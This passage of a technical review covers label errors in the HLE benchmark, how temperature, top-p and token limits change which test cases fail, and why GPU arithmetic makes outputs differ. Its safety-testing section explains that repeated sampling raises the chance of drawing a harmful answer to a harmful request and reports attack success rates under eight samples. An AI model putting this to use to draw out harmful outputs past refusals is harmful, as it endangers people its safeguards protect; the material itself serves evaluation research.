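One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it and expect it to be a solid. The question tests trivia and its reference answer isn't clearly correct, so naming another gas is weak evidence that a model lacks chemical knowledge.

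Phan and colleagues responded by auditing two samples of 300 questions. After the first audit, they revised or removed questions with similar faults. They also let the original contributors defend disputed answers, and arrived at an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%. It rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%, when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer objected. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from different rules for resolving disagreements. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the evidence that settled the matter, such as a paper from decades ago.

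*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit from Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions with help from outside experts and language models. It accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689.

| Audit | Questions checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 29% conflict with the literature |
| Phan and colleagues, general | Sample of 300 | 15.4% disputed by experts |
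| Phan and colleagues, targeted | Subset in biology, chemistry and health | About 18% disputed by experts |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 accepted, 1,143 repaired, 689 undecided |

Many of the repairs in the last row changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others fixed formatting, so the row doesn't show that most of the answers are wrong. We can use the accuracy figures for text-only questions to estimate how many repairs did affect scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose text or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the full exam. If its other results stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the total. The estimate is similar for most of the other models.

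GPT-5.2's score on the repaired questions rose from 14.4% before the repairs to 52.5% afterwards, compared with 43.3% on the whole repaired exam. So the repaired questions were easier than average, as we would expect if ordinary questions had passed the screen because their reference answers were wrong. But models also helped with the repairs, and experts could recheck a question if several strong models failed it. This may have pushed the new answers towards what models tend to say. The seven models compared kept the same order after the repairs, except that two previously tied models were now 0.6 points apart.

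It can be hard to decide that an answer is wrong, as one corrected label shows. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asks for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because a processor uses different routines for drafting and checking, which round differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. On a real machine the original answer may well be correct, but a model that gives it is now marked wrong.

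The organisers also maintain a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, which they update with feedback from outside experts. For the release of 17 September 2026, they replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. If "easy" means that current models answer them correctly, this is another failure screen and could introduce new wrong labels unless the replacements are checked more closely than the original questions were.

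The remaining errors matter more as scores rise. If 15.4% of the reference answers are wrong and no model ever matches them, those questions would account for about 16% of GPT-4o's failures on the original exam, but about a third of the failures of the model that scored 54.8%.

### Did the screen cause the errors?

FutureHouse blamed the errors on the way the organisers selected questions, and Ríos repeats this explanation. We can't confirm it from an error rate measured after screening, because the formula has two unknowns. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the model screen, so f was roughly 0.19. If every question with a wrong answer survived (c = 1), then only 2.9% of submissions had wrong answers, compared with 15.4% of survivors. If questions with wrong answers survived no more often than others (c = f), the error rate was 15.4% both before and after the screen. Nobody has published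 an audit of the rejected submissions that we could use to determine which case is closer to the truth.

The screen very likely raised the share of wrong labels. It rejected a written-answer question when at least one model gave the reference answer, and an answer that a model reaches independently is more likely to be correct. But other causes may have contributed as much. Experts make more mistakes on questions at the edge of their field, whether or not those questions are tested on models. Reviewers had little time. The organisers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web, which are the easiest answers for a reviewer to confirm.

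Cleaning a dataset after screening it for model failures can hide a rise in wrong labels caused by the screening. AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures that people wrote to fool a model, has fewer disputed answers than the unscreened VQA v2 set (10.5% against 19.2%). Guo had expected AdVQA to have more, and afterwards suggested that it had fewer because its builders removed questions that annotators judged invalid.

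Guo's ImageNet experiment avoids these problems because it compares the same images before and after screening, with no cleaning in between. The screening therefore caused the rise from 11.1% to 61%. But the wrong label may not be the only reason the classifiers failed on each of those images. A blurred photograph can mislead both the annotator and the classifier, and the classifier would then fail even if the label were corrected.

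## How do decoding settings change which cases fail?

Temperature mostly changes the results of borderline cases, in which the model gives substantial probability to both a good and a bad answer. Greedy decoding makes such a case pass every time or fail every time, apart from small variations between runs, while sampling produces both results. A limit on output length can affect more cases, making a model fail hundreds of questions that it would otherwise answer correctly.

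### From logits to samples

Suppose a user sends a harmful request, and the model's first token decides what follows. "I" and "As" begin refusals, and "Sure" begins a harmful answer. Their logits are 6, 4 and 3, and every other token scores too low to matter. To sample a token at temperature T, the software takes four steps:

1. It divides each logit by T. At T = 1, they stay at 6, 4 and 3.
2. It raises e to the power of each result, which gives 403.4, 54.6 and 20.1.
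3. It divides each of these numbers by their total, 478.1. The probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.
4. It draws one token at random with these probabilities.

| First token | Logit | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 6 | 100% | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| "As" | 4 | 0% | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| "Sure" | 3 | 0% | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

Greedy decoding always takes "I", so the harmful answer never appears. At temperature 1, it appears in about one sample in 24.

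Greedy decoding can also produce failures that most samples avoid. If "Sure" had a probability of 40% and the other two tokens 30% each, the greedy answer would always be harmful, although 60% of samples would be refusals. A greedy result therefore doesn't estimate the failure probability under sampling. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training models with verified examples, points out that two models with very different failure probabilities can give identical greedy answers.

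Temperature is rarely the only sampling setting. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that very unlikely tokens can spoil a text when the software occasionally picks one. Many systems therefore exclude them. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "I" and "As" already add up to 95.8%, so the software drops "Sure" and the harmful answer disappears again. At T = 2 they add up to only 86%, so "Sure" stays. If a dataset builder reports the temperature but not p, readers can't tell whether this failure was possible.

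### How often does one run mislead?

Many safety tests send each harmful request to a model only once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how much the result depends on temperature and seed. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. They answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the share of requests with a flip, meaning that the five seeds did not all get the same label.

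| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the seed can't cause the flips at temperature 0. Some come from small numerical differences between runs, and some come from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text all five times for 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. Larsen had left the judge, Haiku, at its default temperature of 1, so the scoring was partly random.

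For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often the label from a single run matches the most common label across all five runs, this time using labels from Llama 3.1 70B. They matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three runs instead of one raised agreement at temperature 1 to 94.8%.

These agreement rates probably overstate reliability, because the five-seed result is itself an estimate and includes the run being tested. If a model is equally likely to refuse a request or comply, a single run will match the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time, but the majority of five new runs only 50% of the time. Five runs can also give the wrong majority. If the model complies 30% of the time, it will comply in most of the five runs about 16% of the time.

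The choice of judge also affects the agreement rate for a single run, which equals the average share of the five runs that have the most common label. At temperature 1, this rate is 92.6% with Haiku's labels, instead of 90.3%.

Higher temperatures did not always add failures. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests this may be because the text became less coherent. Instability was concentrated in certain topics. In an exploratory analysis that sorted requests by keyword, 89% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. Models may have had clearer training on self-harm than on when they are allowed to reproduce copyrighted text.

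### One fixed output or many samples?

Researchers disagree about whether a test should aim for one repeatable output or measure the whole range of outputs. Thinking Machines, the company behind the Feynman experiment, treats variation between identical requests as a fault that engineers can fix. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, argue that software teams need repeatable outputs to tell a real change in behaviour from numerical noise, and that auditors in finance, healthcare and law may need to replay the exact response a model gave.

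Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that a single deterministic output hides failures that users will meet. If each independent sample is harmful with probability q, the probability of at least one harmful answer in k samples is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 16 samples is 15%. In the example above, where q is 4.2%, it is about 50%. Testing only the greedy answer would show no risk in either case if that answer was safe.

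The formula is correct, but the evidence for the size of the effect in real models is weaker. Joshi and colleagues report that attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeed 6% of the time with greedy decoding and 32% of the time when the attacker gets eight samples. Their captions describe these results as simulations, so the results illustrate the argument more than they test it.

The comparison also changes both the decoding method and the number of attempts. If each sample had a 4.7% chance of being harmful on every prompt, 32% of prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in eight samples, even though the failure rate per sample would be lower than the 6% under greedy decoding. Comparing greedy decoding with one sample per prompt, drawn at the same temperature as the eight, would separate the two effects.

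*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found a much smaller risk for prompts that models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, 0.72 to 1.40% of the samples for these prompts were harmful, depending on the model. Eight samples would therefore include a harmful one for at most about 6 to 11% of the prompts, and for fewer if the harmful samples came from the same few prompts. But this group excludes all prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, and sampling can also turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

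The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic outputs for debugging and regression testing (checking that a change hasn't broken something that worked), but object to making them the norm for evaluation and everyday use. Outputs can also be repeatable without greedy decoding. If the underlying computation repeats exactly, sampling with the same seed gives the same answer, so a collector can draw 20 samples per case, store each sample's seed, and replay any failure later.

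The better approach depends on what the failure set is for. A developer tracing a crash or a wrong answer needs to reproduce that particular output. Someone who wants to know how often users will meet a failure needs repeated samples at the settings users get, and greedy runs are right only if the product uses greedy decoding. The same applies to training cases for an error detector, because the detector will have to find errors in the kinds of output the product produces.

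Decoding settings may matter less when the model lacks the knowledge a task requires. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether programming models could use functions that software libraries had recently added or changed. They kept a task only if the model failed it in three samples at temperature 0.8, then tested the same model with greedy decoding. Without information about the function, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 0.8% of its 1,670 remaining tasks, and it solved 2.1% when given five new samples per task. Regression to the mean therefore had little effect, probably because a model can seldom guess how to use a function it has never seen.

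The same study also suggests that one greedy answer per task is a poor basis for explaining individual failures. The researchers sorted failures into six categories, such as choosing the wrong function or giving it the wrong arguments. Among tasks with at least one failure in five samples, 38 to 53% had failures in more than one category, depending on how much information the model received. Shuffling the categories between tasks raised this share to 61 to 80%, so failures on the same task tended to resemble each other. Over all tasks, the main failure patterns were similar under greedy decoding and sampling, so a single run may be enough to estimate how common each category is. However, a single run can't show that a given task has only one kind of failure.

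### Answers that run out of room

Evaluation software usually stops a model after a set number of tokens. An answer cut off at this limit is truncated, and most scoring rules mark it wrong if they can't find a final answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and changed only the token limit. The failure counts below are calculated from the accuracy figures.

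| Limit, in tokens | Truncated answers | Accuracy | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% | 1,318 |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% | 1,255 |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% | 639 |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% | 105 |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% | 90 |

The model failed 639 problems with a limit of 256 tokens but only 90 with the highest limit, so it would have solved at least 549 of the 639 (86%) with the highest limit. A researcher who studied those 639 failures would mostly be studying answers that were too long for the 256-token limit.

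Even a small share of truncated answers can dominate a failure set. Let ρ be the share of answers that reach the limit, a_t the accuracy on those answers, and a_c the accuracy on complete ones. The share of failures that are truncated is

ρ(1 − a_t) / [ρ(1 − a_t) + (1 − ρ)(1 − a_c)]

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) found that, on GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, models that write out long reasoning were 99.0% accurate on complete answers and 31.8% accurate on truncated ones. At those accuracies, if just 5% of answers were truncated, those answers would make up 78% of the failures.

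A token limit also lowers accuracy much more for some models than for others. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning wrote about 6,066 tokens per answer, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 53.5% with a limit of 1,024. The ordinary Phi-4 used about 379 tokens and scored 78.9%. Short answers can be almost as accurate as long ones when a model is trained to write them. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that a limit of 2,048 tokens cut the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 62.4% to 31.9%, while versions trained to write answers of about that length scored 61.0 to 62.3%.

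Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, compared four models at seven token limits. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Qwen-3 32B hit the 4,096-token limit on 59.7% of questions, while LLaMA-3.3 70B hit it on 0.5%. Because they scored truncated answers as wrong, truncation accounted for at least 59.7% of Qwen's failures. If Qwen were the filter model for a hard benchmark, the screen would favour questions that need long answers over questions that are difficult for models in general.

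Removing the truncated answers adds another selection effect because models tend to finish easier questions. Only 71 of the 198 questions got a finished answer from all four models. GPT-OSS 20B scored 85.9% on those, compared with 51.0% on the full set. Removing truncated answers can also change the ranking. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B scored highest on the full set, but Qwen-3 32B scored highest on the questions that all four models finished. Keeping truncated answers in the dataset under a separate label, or running them again with a higher token limit, is safer.

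A high token limit doesn't always prevent truncation. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), fewer than 1% of answers to MATH-500 were truncated with a limit of 32,768 tokens. But on AIME, which has harder problems, the four reasoning models in the study reached the limit 7 to 11% of the time.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that raising the token limit sometimes made models lose a correct answer, on 3 to 19% of questions even when they counted only complete answers. They attribute this to overthinking. That explanation is doubtful because they used greedy decoding, and the limit only determines when the software stops the model. An answer that ends within 1,024 tokens should therefore be identical with a limit of 2,048. Unless the prompt also changed with the limit, the answers were more likely lost because greedy outputs varied between runs.

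### A date in the prompt

A chat template is the text that software adds around a user's message before passing it to the model. The template for Llama 3.2 normally inserts the current date, so the model can receive different text for the same message on different days. Cooper and colleagues noticed this while comparing greedy outputs from different Nvidia processors. When their runs extended over two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different outputs on different processors, in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no differences. The date change also made runs with different seeds on one processor look inconsistent. Using the same date in every run removed the problem.

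The model had received different inputs, so the hardware did not cause these differences. The 37.6% includes any difference in the generated text, so the share of answers that changed from right to wrong was probably smaller. Anyone who reruns a Llama 3.2 failure set on a later day will have the same problem unless they keep the date in the prompt the same. Comparing the complete prompts, including the template text, will reveal the problem.

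## Why does the same model answer differently on different hardware, and can this be prevented?

The same model can answer differently on different hardware because computers round the result of every addition, and different processors add the same numbers in different orders. The logits therefore vary slightly between machines. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and so change the rest of the answer. Engineers can largely prevent this, but only on machines they control, and doing so slows the model down.

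### From a rounding error to a different answer

The order of addition can change a result, as with 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰. Yuan and colleagues give a less extreme example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If the small numbers are added to 1 one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

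Each layer of a model multiplies matrices, and each entry in the result is typically a sum of thousands of products. A logit is computed from many of these sums.

The gaps between neighbouring numbers also grow with their size. Between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, BF16 numbers lie 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart, as *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) explains. For numbers between 16 and 32, e is 4, so the gap is 2⁻³, or 0.125. In the same range, the gap is about 0.016 in FP16 and 0.000002 in FP32.

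Suppose a model computes logits of 20.01 for token A and 20.05 for token B. BF16 stores both as 20, and the software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, usually choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If that is A, the model outputs A. On another processor, the logit for B comes out as 20.07, which BF16 stores as 20.125, so the model outputs B instead.

To state the condition in general, let g_A be the top token's logit minus another token's logit on processor A, and let g_B be the difference between the same two logits on processor B. The shift between the processors is Δ = g_A − g_B. The other token overtakes the top one if g_B is negative, which means that

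Δ > g_A

An error that shifts both logits equally doesn't affect which of the two tokens the model picks. In the near-tie between "know" and "have", the gap between the logits changed by about 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

Measurements confirm that tokens change mostly at near-ties. Du and colleagues ran the small model TinyLlama on 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and FP16, and 59 of the answers differed. In 30 of the 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts diverged. Where the answers agreed, the median margin at comparable points was about 5.9. *FACT* (2026) compared ordinary decoding with speculative decoding, which in theory should give the same text. In BF16, the two methods chose different next tokens at 128 of 12,800 positions. At all 128, the top two logits were within two BF16 steps of each other, and about 92% were exact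 ties.

### How often does a token change?

Narrow margins are rare, but a long answer has many positions where one can occur. Cooper and colleagues measured the margin at 2.6 million positions in generated text. The median ranged from 4 to 19 across models, but about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1. For small x, the share of positions with a margin below x was roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17.

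In BF16, moving from one type of processor to another shifted the margin by a median of 0.063. Only shifts in one direction can change the token, so the probability of a change at a given position is about

p ≈ ½ρ|Δ|

and the probability that an answer of L tokens changes somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. If ρ is 0.1 and every shift has the median size, p is about 0.3%. An answer of 300 tokens then has a 61% chance of changing, and one of 1,000 tokens a 96% chance.

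Cooper and colleagues did this calculation with the measured distributions of margins and shifts. The median ratio of predicted to measured rates was 1.5, so the theory gives the right order of magnitude but tends to overestimate. Because p is proportional to the shift, making the arithmetic ten times as precise makes changes about ten times rarer, but only identical arithmetic rules them out.

After the first difference, the model is continuing two different texts. In *FACT*, the two decoding methods agreed on 99% of tokens when both received the same preceding text, but on only 79.9% when each continued from its own. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran each request to Llama 3.1 8B alone and then alongside other requests. The two answers commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but hardly at all after the first difference. This comparison is position by position, so one extra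 word can make identical sentences after it count as different.

### Why processors add in different orders

Most language models run on GPUs, processors with many cores that work in parallel. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, and it must divide the work among the cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two cores. If it is the only request, the kernel gives each core half of the sum and then combines the halves, which produces (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core has enough work without splitting a sum, so it adds all four numbers of one request in sequence, which produces ((a + b) + c) + d.

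The number of cores has a similar effect. Nvidia's A100 has 108 cores, the H100 has 114 and the L40S has 142. When Cooper and colleagues applied a common rule for keeping all cores busy, it divided the same sum into 2 parts on the A100, 16 on the H100 and 8 on the L40S.

Software libraries also contain many kernels for the same operation and select one according to the type of GPU and the size of the matrices. Some software times several candidates on the GPU in use and keeps the fastest, which is called autotuning. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same autotuning search on the three GPUs, it selected the same configuration for only three of nine matrix sizes. Repeating the search on one A100 changed the selection for one of the nine, because two candidates were almost equally fast. Even two identical machines may therefore run different kernels. However, a different configuration doesn't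 always change the order of addition, and the three GPUs still gave identical results for seven of the nine sizes.

Running the same kernel everywhere isn't always enough either, because of tensor cores, the circuits built for multiplying matrices. Nvidia doesn't officially document how they round internally. In all nine of Cooper and colleagues' tests with tensor cores and TF32, the A100 and L40S gave identical results and the H100 differed from both. The GPUs' ordinary FP32 instructions, which follow the public IEEE 754 standard for arithmetic, gave identical results on all three.

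Researchers can also use TF32 without knowing it. Triton, a language for writing kernels, uses it by default for FP32 numbers on recent Nvidia GPUs. PyTorch, the most common software for building models, has a setting that turns TF32 off, but it doesn't affect kernels written in Triton. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, TF32's rounding error was about 160 times that of true FP32, roughly the level of BF16. A dataset described as "FP32" may therefore come from much less precise calculations.

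Two programs running the same model can give different outputs even on the same machine. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared two implementations of attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens. One rounds an intermediate result that the other keeps in FP32. When everything ran in FP32, the two implementations agreed to within 0.0001 on every logit. In BF16, switching between them changed the top token on 8.0% of prompts.

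### The effect of other people's requests

Some kernels add results from parallel cores in the order the cores finish, which can vary between runs. Many accounts blame this for nondeterminism, but Thinking Machines argued in September 2025 that the explanation is mostly wrong for language models, which don't normally need such kernels to generate text. As a check, the company multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

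Thinking Machines attributes the variation to batch size, which changes with the load on the server and affects how the kernels divide their sums. The server would repeat its answers exactly if it received the same set of requests again, but a user can't control or see what other users are sending. A server that used CPUs instead of GPUs would have the same problem. The company demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums with individual terms as large as a million.

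The 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. When Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is the strongest evidence that changes in the order of addition caused the differences.

This establishes the cause for one model on one server. The company believes the same cause is the main one at nearly all services that run language models. That is plausible, but the company did not test commercial services. A service that uses several types of GPU would have a second, probably large, source of variation. When Cooper and colleagues repeated greedy runs on a single GPU, up to 25% of the comparisons between runs showed a difference, whereas at least 31% of problems differed between types of GPU. The percentages aren't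 fully comparable, because a problem counted as different between GPUs if any of up to nine comparisons showed a difference.

In the single-GPU tests, all 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics exam fit into one batch of 32, so each problem ran alongside the same others every time. Two of the three models repeated all their answers exactly, which fits the batch explanation well. The answers of the third, Llama 3.2 3B, still differed in 17.8% of comparisons, so something else must have varied in its runs.

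The load on a server affects both the batch size and the way the server processes each prompt. The server may split a long prompt into several pieces, or reuse stored results from an earlier request with the same beginning. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a deterministic system as one that, regardless of these changes, always produces bit-for-bit identical logits from the same prompt and initial sampler state, given a fixed model and deployment.

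Qin and colleagues tested two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, in modes that are supposed to be batch-invariant or deterministic. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM passed every test. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed some tests of every kind, including simple changes of batch size. The tests compared logits, not tokens, so many of these failures would not change any text. Still, a mode that works for one model may not work for another.

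### How much do outputs differ between machines?

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They used greedy decoding throughout. They report that in BF16, accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

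Across the 12 setups, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, so the model must have solved at least six more of the 30 problems on the best setup than on the worst. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens.

This is the most extreme result in the study. The same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on AIME. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the number of problems and the length of the answers.

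More precise formats helped, though not in every case. The AIME figure for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 9.15 points in BF16 to 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For a similar model based on Llama, it rose from 4.60 in BF16 to 6.00 in FP16. On MATH500, more than 90% of the DeepSeek-Qwen model's answers differed in some way between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Cooper and colleagues changed only the type of GPU, comparing the A100, L40S and H100 at a batch size of 32. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. In BF16, the share of problems on which a model's output differed between at least two GPUs ranged from 30.81%, for Llama 3.2 3B on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, to 100%, for two of the models on AIME. These figures count a problem if even one token differed, whether or not the final answer changed. The first difference appeared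 after an average of 65 to 208 tokens.

The median margin at the first differing token was 0.125, which is exactly one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, as in the "know" and "have" example. With more precise arithmetic, the median margin at the first differing token fell to between 0.00001 and 0.00007. The condition Δ > g_A predicts this, because a smaller shift can only overturn a smaller margin.

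### Making token changes rarer

The simplest remedy is to run everything in FP32. Different GPUs still add numbers in different orders, but the rounding errors are so small that they rarely change a token. Yuan and colleagues estimate that a model needs twice as much memory and time in FP32 as in BF16.

They designed LayerCast, which needs 34% less memory than full FP32. It stores the weights of the model's large matrix multiplications in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication, so all the arithmetic happens in FP32. Fewer than 3.4% of problems gave different texts across setups. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, which varied only the type of GPU, no more than 0.51% gave different texts. LayerCast remains slow because the GPU has to read a full FP32 copy of the weights for every token, and reading the weights takes much of the time.

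Du and colleagues tried an approach that needs even less computation. It uses FP32 only for the model's last step, calculating the logits, and only when the margin is below 0.001. This happened at about 1% of tokens and added less than 4% to the running time. The share of texts that were identical in BF16 and FP16 rose by up to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated. Using FP32 in more of the model reduced the share of identical texts from 63% to 44%, so partial increases in precision can make agreement worse.

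### Fixing the order of addition

Batch-invariant kernels address the cause of the errors, not just their size, but they can't use the fastest way of dividing the work at each batch size. In Thinking Machines' test, a server took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with these kernels and 26 seconds without them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the same approach. Gond and colleagues measured a 24 to 36% drop in tokens per second in SGLang's deterministic mode. For much larger models in vLLM, Zhao and colleagues found drops of up to 74%.

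Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and hold the batch size constant instead. Their system, CoRun, processes each new prompt separately. When it generates text, it pads every batch to 256 tokens with dummy tokens. This produced 15 to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. CoRun suits large evaluations, but it wastes most of its computation when only a few requests are running.

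Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, lets the server generate text in the normal way and checks it afterwards:

1. The server generates a block of tokens, for example 64, with the fast kernels and whatever other requests are running.
2. A verifier recalculates the whole block in a batch of fixed size, which always uses the same order of addition. This is much faster than generating the tokens one at a time.
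3. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the verifier's token at that point, and discards the rest.
4. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with the verifier's, so that small errors don't carry over, and then continues generating.

In the worst of eight workloads, the server had to recalculate 11% of the tokens. The main advantage is that only the requests that need repeatable answers need the extra computation. With 11 requests running, one of which had to be repeatable, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode and 931 with no guarantee of repeatability.

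All three methods work only for a fixed execution setup. Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't hold if the GPU type, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes the last of these limits with kernels that give identical results however many GPUs share the model.

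Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse addresses differences caused by the type of GPU. It uses only the standard FP32 instructions, avoids tensor cores and autotuning, and splits every sum according to a rule that depends on the size of the matrices but not on the GPU. The model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, gave identical results on the A100, L40S and H100. The results also didn't depend on the batch size during text generation, for batches of up to 64.

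ReproFuse doesn't fix the order of addition in the rest of the model. Between the A100 and L40S, 98.4% of positions had identical margins, but in comparisons with the H100 only 9.6% did, because the software uses a different attention kernel on the H100. Across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, one problem produced different text, though the final answer was the same. ReproFuse therefore makes token changes between GPUs extremely rare in complete answers, but doesn't rule them out.

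| Remedy | What it guarantees | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full FP32 | Nothing, but token changes are rare | About twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | Nothing, but token changes are rare | 34% less memory than full FP32, but slower than ReproFuse |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Same output at any batch size, for a fixed setup | 24 to 74% fewer tokens per second in the tests above |
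| LLM-42 | Same output for chosen requests, for a fixed setup | Up to 11% of tokens recalculated, plus the checking |
| ReproFuse | Identical linear layers on three types of GPU | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but typical matrix multiplications take 2.4 to 5.6 times as long as in TF32 |

Reproducing a randomly sampled answer also requires tying the random numbers to the request rather than to its position in the batch. Otherwise, the same seed will produce different draws when that position changes. CoRun and SGLang's deterministic mode both handle this.

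A repeatable answer is also no more likely to be correct. Cooper and colleagues found that ReproFuse and LayerCast had practically the same accuracy. At a near-tie, a fixed order of addition may lead to a wrong answer where another, equally valid order would have led to the right one.

### What a commercial API leaves out of reach

Researchers who can only send requests to a company's API can't use any of these remedies, because all of them change the software that runs the model. They usually can't choose the GPU, number format, kernels or batch size, or even find out what they were.

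Gond and colleagues propose a setting that would let customers ask for a repeatable answer to a particular request. The provider would have to offer it, and the guarantee would end whenever the provider changed the hardware or the kernels. Without it, a researcher can send the same request many times and count the failures. But if a case fails on Monday and passes on Tuesday, the researcher can't tell from the answers alone whether the cause was a different batch, GPU or model version.

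## How much do hardware and precision change which cases fail?

In two studies that ran models entirely in FP32, switching hardware or software changed none of the planned decisions. Lower-precision formats changed between 2 decisions in 10,000 and several in 100, and long written answers can change far more often. The overall score usually stays about the same, so checking only the score won't reveal that different cases now fail.

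### Text, scores and conclusions

A different execution setup can change the text of an answer, the score of a case, or a conclusion about the whole dataset. Text changes are the most common, but many don't affect the score. Score flips in opposite directions cancel out, so they may leave a conclusion unchanged.

The changes can almost completely cancel out. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) tested programs that convert a trained model to run on phones or faster servers. One program converted the image classifier ResNet-50 to INT8, which stores numbers as 8-bit integers. The original and the INT8 version then classified the same 7,854 photographs. The last two counts in the table are calculated from the reported share of changed answers, 4.07%.

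| Original model | INT8 version | Photographs | Effect on accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 102 | +1.30 |
| Right | Wrong | 114 | −1.45 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different answer | 104 | 0 |
| Any | Same answer as the original | 7,534 | 0 |

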